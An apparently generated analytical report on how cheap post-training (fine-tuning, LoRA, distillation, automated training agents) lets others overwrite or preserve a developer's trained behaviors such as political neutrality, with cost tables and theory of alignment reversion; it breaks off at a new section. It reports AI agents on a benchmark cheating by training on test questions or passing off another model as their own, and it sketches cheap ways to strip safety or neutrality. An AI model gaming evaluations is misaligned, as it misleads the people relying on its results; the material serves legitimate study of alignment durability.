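# Falling post-training costs and how long a developer's behavioral choices last in released models

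## How developers set a model's behavior and how others change it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The developer that trains one also decides how it should act, including which requests it refuses, which values it expresses, and how it answers questions on which people disagree. A behavioral choice is a decision of this kind that the developer puts into effect by training. After release, other people can train the model further, train new models on its output, or replace it with a newer one, and the training involved keeps getting cheaper. How long a behavioral choice lasts therefore depends largely on people other than the developer.

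Some developers publish their choices. OpenAI has published its Model Spec, a long set of rules with sample answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models states their intended values and behavior, and Anthropic uses it in training (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026). The team behind Apertus, an open Swiss model, drew up a charter of 11 principles from Swiss and global constitutional norms and surveyed Swiss residents to check that they agreed with it (*Apertus*, 2025). Users of most released models, though, can observe a behavior but not the intent behind it (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

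A model's trained behavior can differ from its developer's written rules even before anyone else modifies the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training lags behind changes to the rules and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. No training set covers every situation that users will bring. A model can also produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. The trained behavior, rather than the written rule, is what lasts or disappears after release.

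### A model that does not take sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models, broadly, not to take sides on contested political questions. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to answer a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal by describing the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should say clearly that it is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists similar aims, including using neutral terminology, not volunteering political opinions, and being able to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

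Breaches of neutrality can be blatant or slight. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists personal opinions, lopsided coverage and emotionally charged language as the usual forms. To look for such breaches, Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy, and has another model compare the depth and quality of the two responses. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Anyone could run the same pairs on a retrained copy to check whether it is still neutral. The result would depend somewhat on the test, though, because, as Anthropic concedes, there is no agreed definition of political bias.

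Political neutrality is a useful case because people have ordinary reasons to change it. A political party or an advocacy group may want a model that argues its side. Others might damage it without noticing while training the model for a task unrelated to politics.

### How training puts the choice into a model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developer feeds the model a vast body of text. A training example can be half a sentence from a newspaper, such as "The senate voted on Thursday to raise the tax on". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the word that actually came next more probable. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or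 hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", it might produce another survey question or the opening of an angry opinion column, because both follow similar sentences in its training text. Nobody has yet trained it to be neutral, but that text already influences the opinions it expresses. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that a model's opinions and cultural defaults come mainly from the pretraining text and that later training leaves them largely in place. This is best treated as a hypothesis, because Câmara relies on other people's studies for this point and founded a company that builds its own models. The argument still raises a fair question about what opinions a neutral model would express if someone removed its neutrality.

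Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes a model's behavior. Anthropic describes it as the part of training that turns a predictive text model into an AI assistant.

This phase usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. For the tax question, the answer might explain that higher taxes on the wealthy can pay for public services and that many people consider them fair, but that opponents expect them to discourage investment and drive capital abroad. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of that answer. After enough such examples on enough topics, the model tends to give two-sided answers even to questions that weren't in the training examples.

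In preference training, each example contains a prompt, such as "Do you believe in affirmative action?", and two answers. Here, one answer sets out the arguments of both proponents and critics, while the other opens with "Yes" and argues in favor. A person or another model marks the two-sided answer as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

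In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers, and the model writes the answers itself. For example, the prompt might be "Is gun control a good idea?" and the scorer might give high marks for treating both sides fairly. The scorer can be a model fitted to human preferences or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm favors those that score above the rest of the group. Anthropic uses RL to reward answers that fit a list of written traits, one of which begins "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible". The Apertus team similarly used a judge model to score answers against its charter.

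RL from human preferences normally includes a brake, so that the model does not drift too far in pursuit of a high score. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the standard objective in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the score and $\pi$ the model in training. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes against that restraint. The ideal solution takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{\beta r}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. (DPO aims at the same solution without a separate scoring model.)

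Suppose the starting model gives a balanced answer and a partisan answer equally often, and the balanced one scores one point higher. Training raises the balanced answer's share to 73 percent with $\beta = 1$ and to more than 99 percent with $\beta = 5$. In this idealized case, a modest difference in score can make the partisan answer rare, but the model still has a small probability of giving it.

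Developers apply these methods one after another, in varying order. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO. Nothing in the weights marks the developer's last stage as final, and someone who retrains a released model adds another stage with the same methods.

### What others can do after release

The least invasive way to change a model's behavior is to give it instructions, which requires no training. For example, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's model can instruct it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should comply under OpenAI's rules, because neutrality on that topic is a default that explicit instructions can override. Customers cannot override hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a biological weapon. Instructions don't change the model's weights,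 so the default returns when the business removes the instruction.

Changing a model's weights requires access to them, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall open weights after release, and the Apertus team acknowledges that people can fine-tune its model to remove the safety behavior.

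A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. *Model Cards*, from Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website called the Hub, distinguishes four kinds. A fine-tune is the original model after further training. An adapter is a small add-on that changes the original's behavior. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, such as by averaging them. A quantized copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware, usually with the aim of keeping its behavior the same. Uploaders can name the original in their model's description, which lets researchers trace which models some derivatives came from.

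Most adapters come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA instead keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices, and for each matrix $W$ that the user wants to adjust, LoRA trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, a setting that appears in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, and together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. The user can share $B$ and $A$ as a small separate file or add them into $W$ permanently. As long as they stay separate, unloading the adapter restores the original model, including its neutrality.

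Distillation uses the neutral model (the teacher) to train a different model (the student). In the simplest version, a start-up sends the teacher a large set of questions and runs SFT on the student with the answers as the text to imitate. If the start-up also has the teacher's weights, it can train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns at every step to each possible next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. In a third version, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade each token. Thinking Machines, which runs a training service called Tinker, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Imitating a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move. The questions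 need not involve politics. Only experiments can settle whether a student that has seen only the teacher's mathematics also picks up its neutrality.

Outsiders have fewer options with a closed model. The owner may offer fine-tuning as a service, where customers supply training examples and get access to an altered copy that stays on the owner's servers. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, a closed OpenAI model, with both SFT and DPO. The owner decides which methods to offer, can inspect the training data, and can shut down the altered copy. Distillation is harder to police because its simplest form needs only the model's answers, which customers already pay for.

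### What decides how long a choice lasts

The lifespan of a choice is the time after release during which the choice still shows in the copies and descendants of the model that people use. An untouched copy that nobody runs does not extend the lifespan. Descendants include students as well as derivatives, so neutrality can persist in a model that shares no weights with the original. A lifespan will rarely end on a particular day. More likely, the share of use that runs on neutral models will shrink over time, so anyone who wants to give the lifespan as a single number has to say how small a share counts as the end.

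Three things decide the outcome, and any forecast has to combine them.

A campaign group that fine-tunes the neutral model on its own pamphlets is trying to overwrite the developer's decision to make it neutral. A hospital that fine-tunes it on medical notes is not, but its training may still shift the weights behind the neutral answers, because those weights are also used for everything else the model does. The two cases need separate evidence, since the hospital would probably keep the neutrality if it knew how.

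A developer's behavioral choice can remain intact in a model but stop having any effect because everyone has moved to newer models. Thinking Machines published its distillation experiments in October 2025 using two models from the Qwen3 family. By June 2026, it had retired both from Tinker and rewritten its recipes for Qwen3.5 models. People who had downloaded the Qwen3 weights could keep using them, whereas users of a closed model lose access when its owner withdraws it.

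*Inheritance by students and successors.* The original developer may train its next model under the same rule. Another company may train a student model on the neutral model's answers, and the student may acquire the neutrality along with the skills, perhaps without the company wanting it. In both cases the choice passes down a lineage, a chain of models in which each derives from the one before or learns from its outputs, so the choice continues after the first model is replaced.

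A retrained model that takes sides may have lost the ability to be neutral, or it may only have stopped being neutral by default. Dierking and colleagues offer a way to tell these apart by separating a model's default behavior, meaning what it does when the prompt favors no perspective, from its steerability, meaning how well it adopts a perspective when explicitly told to. They divide steering failures into "can't" and "won't" by showing the model two answers and asking which one expresses the requested view. If the model picks correctly but still will not answer that way, they count it as a "won't" failure.

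Their experiments concern opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, but the same method can test for neutrality. A tester could tell the campaign group's partisan model to give both sides. If it does so competently, the developer's choice is still in the weights in some form, and a one-line instruction can bring it back. If it fails, the tester could ask it to pick the balanced answer out of two. Failing that too suggests the choice was erased but doesn't prove it, because a short round of training might restore the behavior faster than teaching it from scratch would.

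A developer's choice lasts, for this report's purposes, only as long as the model shows it by default. A copy that takes sides unless told otherwise no longer shows the choice of neutrality, even if one instruction would restore it. Whether an instruction is enough still matters to anyone who wants the neutrality back, because an instruction costs almost nothing, unlike retraining.

Cheaper post-training can shorten or extend the time a developer's behavioral choices last, through its effects on overwriting, replacement and inheritance. A campaign group can afford to train away a model's political neutrality. A hospital fine-tuning the same model can afford to preserve that neutrality by adding some political questions to its training data, or to restore it afterward by using the original model as a teacher. Lower costs let developers release new models more often, which speeds up replacement,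 but they also let users adapt an old model to a new task instead of abandoning it. Cheap distillation can produce more student models that might inherit the neutrality, but it also leaves their developers with money for further training that could change it.

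## Cost records: what it takes to change a model's behavior

A campaign group that wants a politically neutral model to take its side must pay for computing power, training data, skilled labor, and an evaluation to check the result. For a small job, the computing now costs less than ten dollars. AI models can write much of the data and do some of the skilled work, which has lowered those costs too. Good evaluation and large-scale reinforcement learning remain expensive, though the group may not need much of either.

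### The price of a small fine-tune

Suppose the group has 10,000 500-token examples, each a political question with a partisan answer. Training on the whole set three times means processing 15 million tokens. Together AI, which runs a cloud service for fine-tuning, bills for every token in training and validation, at a rate that depends on model size and training method, according to its *Pricing* page.

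In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed training on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, at 0.44 dollars per million tokens. At that price, the group's job would cost 6.60 dollars. CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* reported that in May 2026 Together AI charged 0.48 dollars per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion weights, so the same job would cost 7.20 dollars.

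The group could also rent a chip and run the training itself. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, rents for 1.30 dollars an hour and can train a model of this size on about 14 million tokens in that time. This lowers the cost to about 1.40 dollars, assuming the group already has working code. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out such chips.

| How the group trains | Dollars per million tokens | Dollars for 15 million tokens |
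|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 8 billion weights, on a rented A100 (Huynh) | about 0.093 | about 1.40 |
| LoRA on Qwen3-8B (Thinking Machines) | 0.44 | 6.60 |
| LoRA at Together AI, up to 16 billion weights (CostBench) | 0.48 | 7.20 |
| Full fine-tuning at Together AI, up to 16 billion weights (CostBench) | 1.20 | 18.00 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 397 billion weights (Thinking Machines) | 6.60 | 99.00 |
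| LoRA on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 2.8 trillion weights (Thinking Machines) | 32.00 | 480.00 |

Actual costs are higher because first attempts often fail. Huynh mentions a tutorial whose author trained Qwen3-8B four times on 7,244 examples and spent about 25 dollars, including the failed runs. Even so, a small organization could afford to retrain the largest model in the table several times.

Fine-tuning was already cheap in March 2023, when a team at Stanford made Alpaca, an early chatbot, for less than $600. Most of the money went on example answers from an OpenAI model. A 2023 study cited by Thinking Machines found that models trained to imitate another model in this way can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Political neutrality is probably closer to style than to knowledge, so this weakness matters less for a group that only wants to change which side a model takes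 than for one trying to make a cheap copy of ChatGPT.

The price of computing has not fallen lately, either. Huynh reports that Thinking Machines raised its training rates by about 10 percent and its text-generation rates by about 50 percent in July 2026, citing rising compute costs. Recent savings have come from getting more out of each hour of computing. With LoRA, a service can keep one copy of the original weights in memory and train many customers' adapters on it. Newer model designs that use only some of their weights for each token also help. Thinking Machines charges 4.10 dollars per million training tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion of its weights for each token, and 1.18 dollars for the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion.

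### On-policy distillation

A bigger saving has come from on-policy distillation, which replaces RL's single score for a whole answer with a grade for every token.

Take a student model that takes sides and a teacher model that is neutral. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt, such as "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", and writes its own answer, which begins "Yes, because".
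2. The teacher processes that answer without writing one of its own. For each token, it outputs the probability that it would have given that token at that point.
3. The training code compares the teacher's probability for each token with the student's.
4. The code updates the student's weights so that tokens the teacher found unlikely become less probable.

The quantity that training reduces is the reverse KL divergence per token:

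$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\right) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $x_{1..t}$ is the text so far, and $x_{t+1}$ is the next token. The divergence is called reverse because it is averaged over text that the student generated. If the student gave "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.005, the logarithms differ by about 4.6, and the token's score is minus 4.6. The word "because" gets almost no penalty, since even a neutral model would give it a high probability after "Yes". The divergence is zero when the student behaves exactly as the teacher would.

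Thinking Machines found this pattern in a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student did the arithmetic but overlooked that ice melts. The heavy penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, while the wrong answer at the end got none, because it was predictable from the preceding text.

The method saves money in other ways too. The teacher only has to process each answer once, which costs much less than writing one. It can also score unfinished answers, and the developer doesn't need a separate scoring model.

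The clearest cost comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose figures Thinking Machines reproduces. The team started with a small Qwen3 model that scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). On-policy distillation reached 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the reinforcement learning run would cost about $35,800 and the distillation run about $3,600.

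Thinking Machines then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 example answers, which brought it to 60 percent on the same test. On-policy distillation raised that to 70 percent in about 150 training steps. The company estimates that this took 9 times less computing than reaching 70 percent with more SFT if the example answers already exist, and 30 times less if the developer has to generate them. Both figures depend on an extrapolation, because the company did not run the longer SFT, which it expected to take about two million prompts.

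These savings depend on already having a suitable teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Most of the compute in RL goes to searching for a good way to behave, and a model that copies the result doesn't have to repeat that search.

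The same should hold for a behavioral choice. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the token probabilities that the method needs, so any open-weight model, neutral or partisan, can serve as a teacher of that behavior to other models. The student must produce the desired behavior at least occasionally, or the method has nothing to reinforce. That is a serious obstacle for teaching new knowledge but probably a small one for political slant, since most chat models can argue a side when asked.

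A group might not need a second model to act as the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor put a hint about the desired behavior into its model's prompt, then used the hinted model as the teacher for the same model without the hint. The model learned to behave as if the hint were always there. Cursor used this to train a coding assistant, but a campaign group could try it with the instruction "argue for our party". If it worked, the model would argue for the party by default, without the instruction in its prompt, and the group would not have to collect any example answers.

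Several large developers had adopted on-policy distillation by mid-2026. The Hugging Face article lists DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, along with Qwen3. The Qwen team distilled a large model into small ones, but many of the others use the method differently. DeepSeek, for example, first trains a separate expert for each subject with SFT and GRPO, then distills all the experts into a single model. Nemotron 3 Ultra was distilled from more than ten such experts. These developers still pay for the experts' RL, so the method saves them less than the Qwen3 comparison might suggest. GLM-5's developers also use distillation to recover abilities that earlier training stages damaged.

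### AI agents that do the training

Fine-tuning used to require someone who could write training code. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) describes how a user of a service such as Together AI uploads a dataset, starts the job from a web page, and downloads an adapter. The user still has to choose the data and settings and notice when training goes wrong, though AI agents are now taking over some of that work.

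*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents can post-train models. Each agent gets a base model, a test to improve on, one H100 chip and ten hours, but no training data or code. The full benchmark pairs four small base models with seven tests, including mathematics, coding and health advice. The base models averaged 7.5 percent, and their developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, raised the base models' average to 9.9 percent. By March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 percent.

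The scores have since risen quickly. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2 percent for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 percent for its own system, in which several agents divide the work. In eight months, the best agents have gone from closing about a third of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions to closing almost three quarters of it.

The agents do best on narrow tasks with clear right answers. The *TrainExplorer* system scored 92 percent on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 85 percent for the developers' own versions. On creative writing, where another model judges the results, it scored 35 percent, while the developers' versions scored 70. Retraining a model to take sides is a narrow task, but as with creative writing, someone has to judge the answers. However, the campaign group can start from a finished chat model and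 change one thing about it, whereas these agents had to turn a base model into something useful.

Agents can train models cheaply. Rank and colleagues put the chip rental at no more than about 30 dollars for each pairing of model and test. In one run, an agent's first attempt at training timed out after several hours, so it cut its data to a tenth of the size and started again. It finished in just over nine hours, and the resulting model solved 37 percent of a set of coding problems, up from none. The fees for the agent itself were 4.62 dollars.

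Some agents, though, cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. A group that relied on such an agent without checking its work could end up with a model that passes the test but behaves differently elsewhere.

The companies that own the strongest closed models could tell their agents to refuse some jobs, such as stripping the safety behavior from another model. Such refusals would be less of an obstacle if open-weight models could do the work instead. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,240 records of stronger models carrying out post-training. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0 percent, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 percent in the same set-up. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open-weight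 model, scored 36.4 percent without any such training. Gao and colleagues published their data, so others can repeat the fine-tuning.

Companies have begun to sell automated retraining as a product. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026), from the start-up Noeri, describes a system that adapts an open-weight model to a customer's task. On a test of finance and law, Noeri's version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 66 percent, compared with 55 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the gain may come from the software around the model, which the system also changes.

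Frontier development still needs skilled researchers despite these savings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to replace the company's own research scientists and engineers. The savings are largest for people making a small change to someone else's model, which is also the case that matters most for overwriting a developer's choice.

### Data, evaluation and large-scale RL

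The 15-million-token example did not include the cost of writing the 10,000 training examples. They total 5 million tokens, which would cost 125 dollars to generate even with Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the most expensive model on Thinking Machines' list. That cost is likely to fall further. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of getting a given level of performance from a model falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. The estimate is for running models rather than training them, but writing examples and judging answers both involve running a model.

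Training examples are expensive when only people can supply them. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 answers, the work would take almost 1,700 hours. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft hosted by Hugging Face, puts the computing cost of fine-tuning at around 10,000 dollars, far more than the small jobs priced here. According to the draft, even that can be negligible compared with the cost of setting up a data pipeline and building evaluation datasets. Thinking Machines warns that teaching a model new knowledge and good behavior together often takes proprietary data and scoring models, which can put it out of reach for all but the leading developers.

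An evaluation can also cost little to run but take work to design. A retrained Qwen3-8B answering Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of political requests at 500 tokens an answer would write 1.35 million tokens, which costs 81 cents at Thinking Machines' rate. Having a stronger model compare the answers would probably cost tens of dollars. But someone first had to write the requests and decide what counts as even-handed. A hospital that wants to know what else its fine-tuning changed has a harder problem, because it needs a test for every behavior it cares about.

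Without tests of this kind, cost records provide little information about behavior. The Qwen3 and PostTrainBench figures mostly measure skills such as mathematics and coding, and they don't show how many examples it takes to make a neutral model partisan. A price of 7 dollars also doesn't show how many people make such a change, or whether the change lasts through the next round of training.

Large-scale RL is still expensive. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained large open-weight models on coding tasks with up to 256 chips at a time. At 2 dollars an hour each, 256 chips cost more than 12,000 dollars a day. Much of that money was wasted. The chips that update the model spent between 30 and 74 percent of their time waiting for other chips to finish generating answers. In one run, the model solved 55 percent of the problems on every attempt. Those problems gave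 GRPO no training signal, because all the answers to each one scored the same.

The cost of a finished run also leaves out the work that led up to it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods, they estimate about 12 percent at Z.ai and about 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, among other things. A company that already knows what works can skip some of this, although Denain and Wu caution that three companies are too few to show how much it would save.

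The campaign group avoids nearly all of these costs because it only wants to change how an existing model behaves. A company that wants a highly capable model has to pay them unless it starts from another developer's weights or trains on another model's answers. Expensive RL therefore gives companies a reason to build on existing models, and their new models may keep some of the original developer's behavioral choices along with the skills.

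## Theory: why trained behavior gives way or holds

Researchers have proposed two mathematical accounts of how further training removes a behavior such as political neutrality. One compares the sizes of a model's training datasets, and the other tracks the model's answers through each step of further training. Both imply that post-training is easy to reverse, but they differ on whether a developer gains anything by doing more of it.

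### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a compression program. A program that predicts text well can store it compactly by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. The average code length for a dataset therefore measures how well the model fits it. Training on several datasets amounts to finding one code for all of them, and the largest dataset has the most influence on that code.

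Take a large pretraining set, a smaller alignment set that teaches the developer's chosen behavior, and a still smaller set that someone else adds later. Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. According to the paper's main theorem, the added data worsens the model's fit to the alignment set roughly $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

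$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathcal{P}_{\theta} \,\|\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\right)$$

The size of dataset $i$, $|\mathcal{D}_i|$, acts as the spring's stiffness, and the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and the dataset's acts as the stretch. Since $F$ is the same for both datasets, the product on the right is also the same for both.

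If the pretraining set has 10 trillion tokens and the alignment set has 10 billion, $k$ is 1,000. Further training that moves the model 0.0002 units away from the pretraining data would move it 0.2 units away from the developer's neutral examples. The model could lose its neutrality but still write as fluently as before.

The factor of 1,000 depends on strong assumptions. Ji and colleagues assume that the probabilities of possible texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. They name this as their main theoretical limitation. Their proof actually gives a ratio of $k/\alpha^2$, where a larger $\alpha$ means fewer extremely common texts. If $k$ is 1,000, the ratio is 250 when $\alpha$ is 2 and 10 when $\alpha$ is 10. They assume that $\alpha$ is large and do not estimate it.

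The proof also has a more serious problem, which is that the theorem has the model losing its fit to both old datasets at once. Before the new data arrives, the model in the proof already has the shortest possible code for the two old datasets combined. Near a minimum, a tiny change leaves the total almost unchanged, so longer codes for one dataset must come with shorter codes for the other. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the average code lengths for the pretraining and alignment sets, then at the start of further training

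$$k\,\Delta L_1 + \Delta L_2 \approx 0$$

This correction keeps the factor of $k$ without requiring a Pareto distribution, but the direction of the change now depends on the new data. If the campaign group's pamphlets resemble the opinionated text in the pretraining set, the model's fit to that set improves slightly, and its fit to the neutral examples worsens by 1,000 times as much. If the new data is unrelated to either set, as the proof assumes, the fit to the neutral examples improves slightly. The mathematics therefore supports reversion only when the new data moves the model toward the pretraining set.

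Another weakness of the proof is that its model learns all its data at once. Developers train in stages, and the last stage has far more influence on behavior than its share of the data would suggest. If it didn't, a small alignment dataset could hardly change a model's behavior.

Ji and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved each at three points during training. Then they trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. This isn't conclusive, because the earlier versions may simply write more predictable text.

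A second set of experiments comes closer to what the campaign group would do. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 opposite examples. Scores dropped steeply at first, then leveled off. They fell faster in models that had seen more of the positive examples. In further tests, they also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared when the models were trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

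The hospital's case is different because its medical notes don't oppose neutrality. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ran a closer test, using safety instead of neutrality. They fine-tuned chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, choosing either those with the largest effect on the weights or those with a moderate effect. The large-effect examples left Qwen-2.5-7B closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 with the moderate-effect examples) and further from its safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). Attacks succeeded 18.4 percent of the time after training on the large-effect examples, 5.8 percent after the moderate-effect examples and 2.1 percent before this fine-tuning.

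Many of the strong-pull examples were short-answer tasks, which conflict with a chat model's tendency to answer at length. A hospital that trains a model to give one-word diagnoses may therefore do more damage than one that trains it to write full notes. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples push the weights back toward their pretrained values. They found a modest effect in the final layer but call this result preliminary.

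### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the model's answers instead of its datasets. Their alignment score is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt drawn from some set:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} \mathbb{I}\left[(x,y)\in\mathcal{A}\right]\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acceptable prompt-answer pairs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a pair in that set and 0 otherwise. For neutrality, $S$ is the share of answers to political questions that give both sides.

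They then work out how one step of SFT changes the score. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token and training on one token does not affect the others' scores directly, the result is

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, s(1-s)\left[(q^+ - q^-)\cdot p \;-\; s\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 \;+\; (1-s)\sum_i (q_i^-)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current score, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $p$ is the distribution of answers in the new training data. The distribution of the model's own answers is $q^+$ when it is neutral and $q^-$ when it is partisan. The full version sums the effects over every token and includes a matrix for how much training on one text changes the model's response to another.

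The term containing $p$ is the driving force. It is positive when the new data looks more like the model's neutral answers than its partisan ones, and negative when the data looks more like the partisan ones.

The other two terms make up the rebound force. Training raises the probability of the answers in the new data and, because probabilities must sum to one, lowers the probability of others, especially those the model currently favors. The sums of squares measure narrowness. A model that always gives the same neutral answer has a sum of 1, while one that gives ten neutral answers equally often has a sum of 0.1.

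A model might be neutral 90 percent of the time and give its partisan answers in ten equally common forms. If its neutral answers come in only two forms, the rebound force is $-0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.44$. With ten forms of neutral answer, it is $-0.08$, less than a fifth as strong. If the hospital's notes resemble neither kind of answer, the driving force is close to zero and the rebound slowly reduces the model's neutrality. The campaign group's pamphlets speed up the loss by adding a negative driving force. The model stays neutral only if someone includes enough neutral examples for the driving force to outweigh the rebound.

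Unlike elasticity, this equation has no term for pretraining. If neutral and partisan answers are equally narrow, the rebound force disappears when the model is neutral half the time, however the base model behaved. The simple version can explain why a strongly one-sided tendency weakens, but not why a model would return specifically to its pretrained behavior.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained models to respond safely to harmful requests and then trained them on unsafe responses. Safety soon fell back to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had first learned to give harmful advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice. By the same logic, the campaign group's partisan model might soon lose its slant if someone else retrains it.

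One experiment tested the effect of narrowness by comparing four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, although all the models started at the same level of safety. This happened even when the second stage used general instructions unrelated to safety. That case is the better test of the rebound force because the driving force should be small.

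These results match the theory's qualitative predictions, but Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces themselves in models of this size. The theory also assumes that one text's influence on another stays roughly stable during training, which is plausible for a short fine-tune but less so for a long one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds at industrial scale.

### Reactivation

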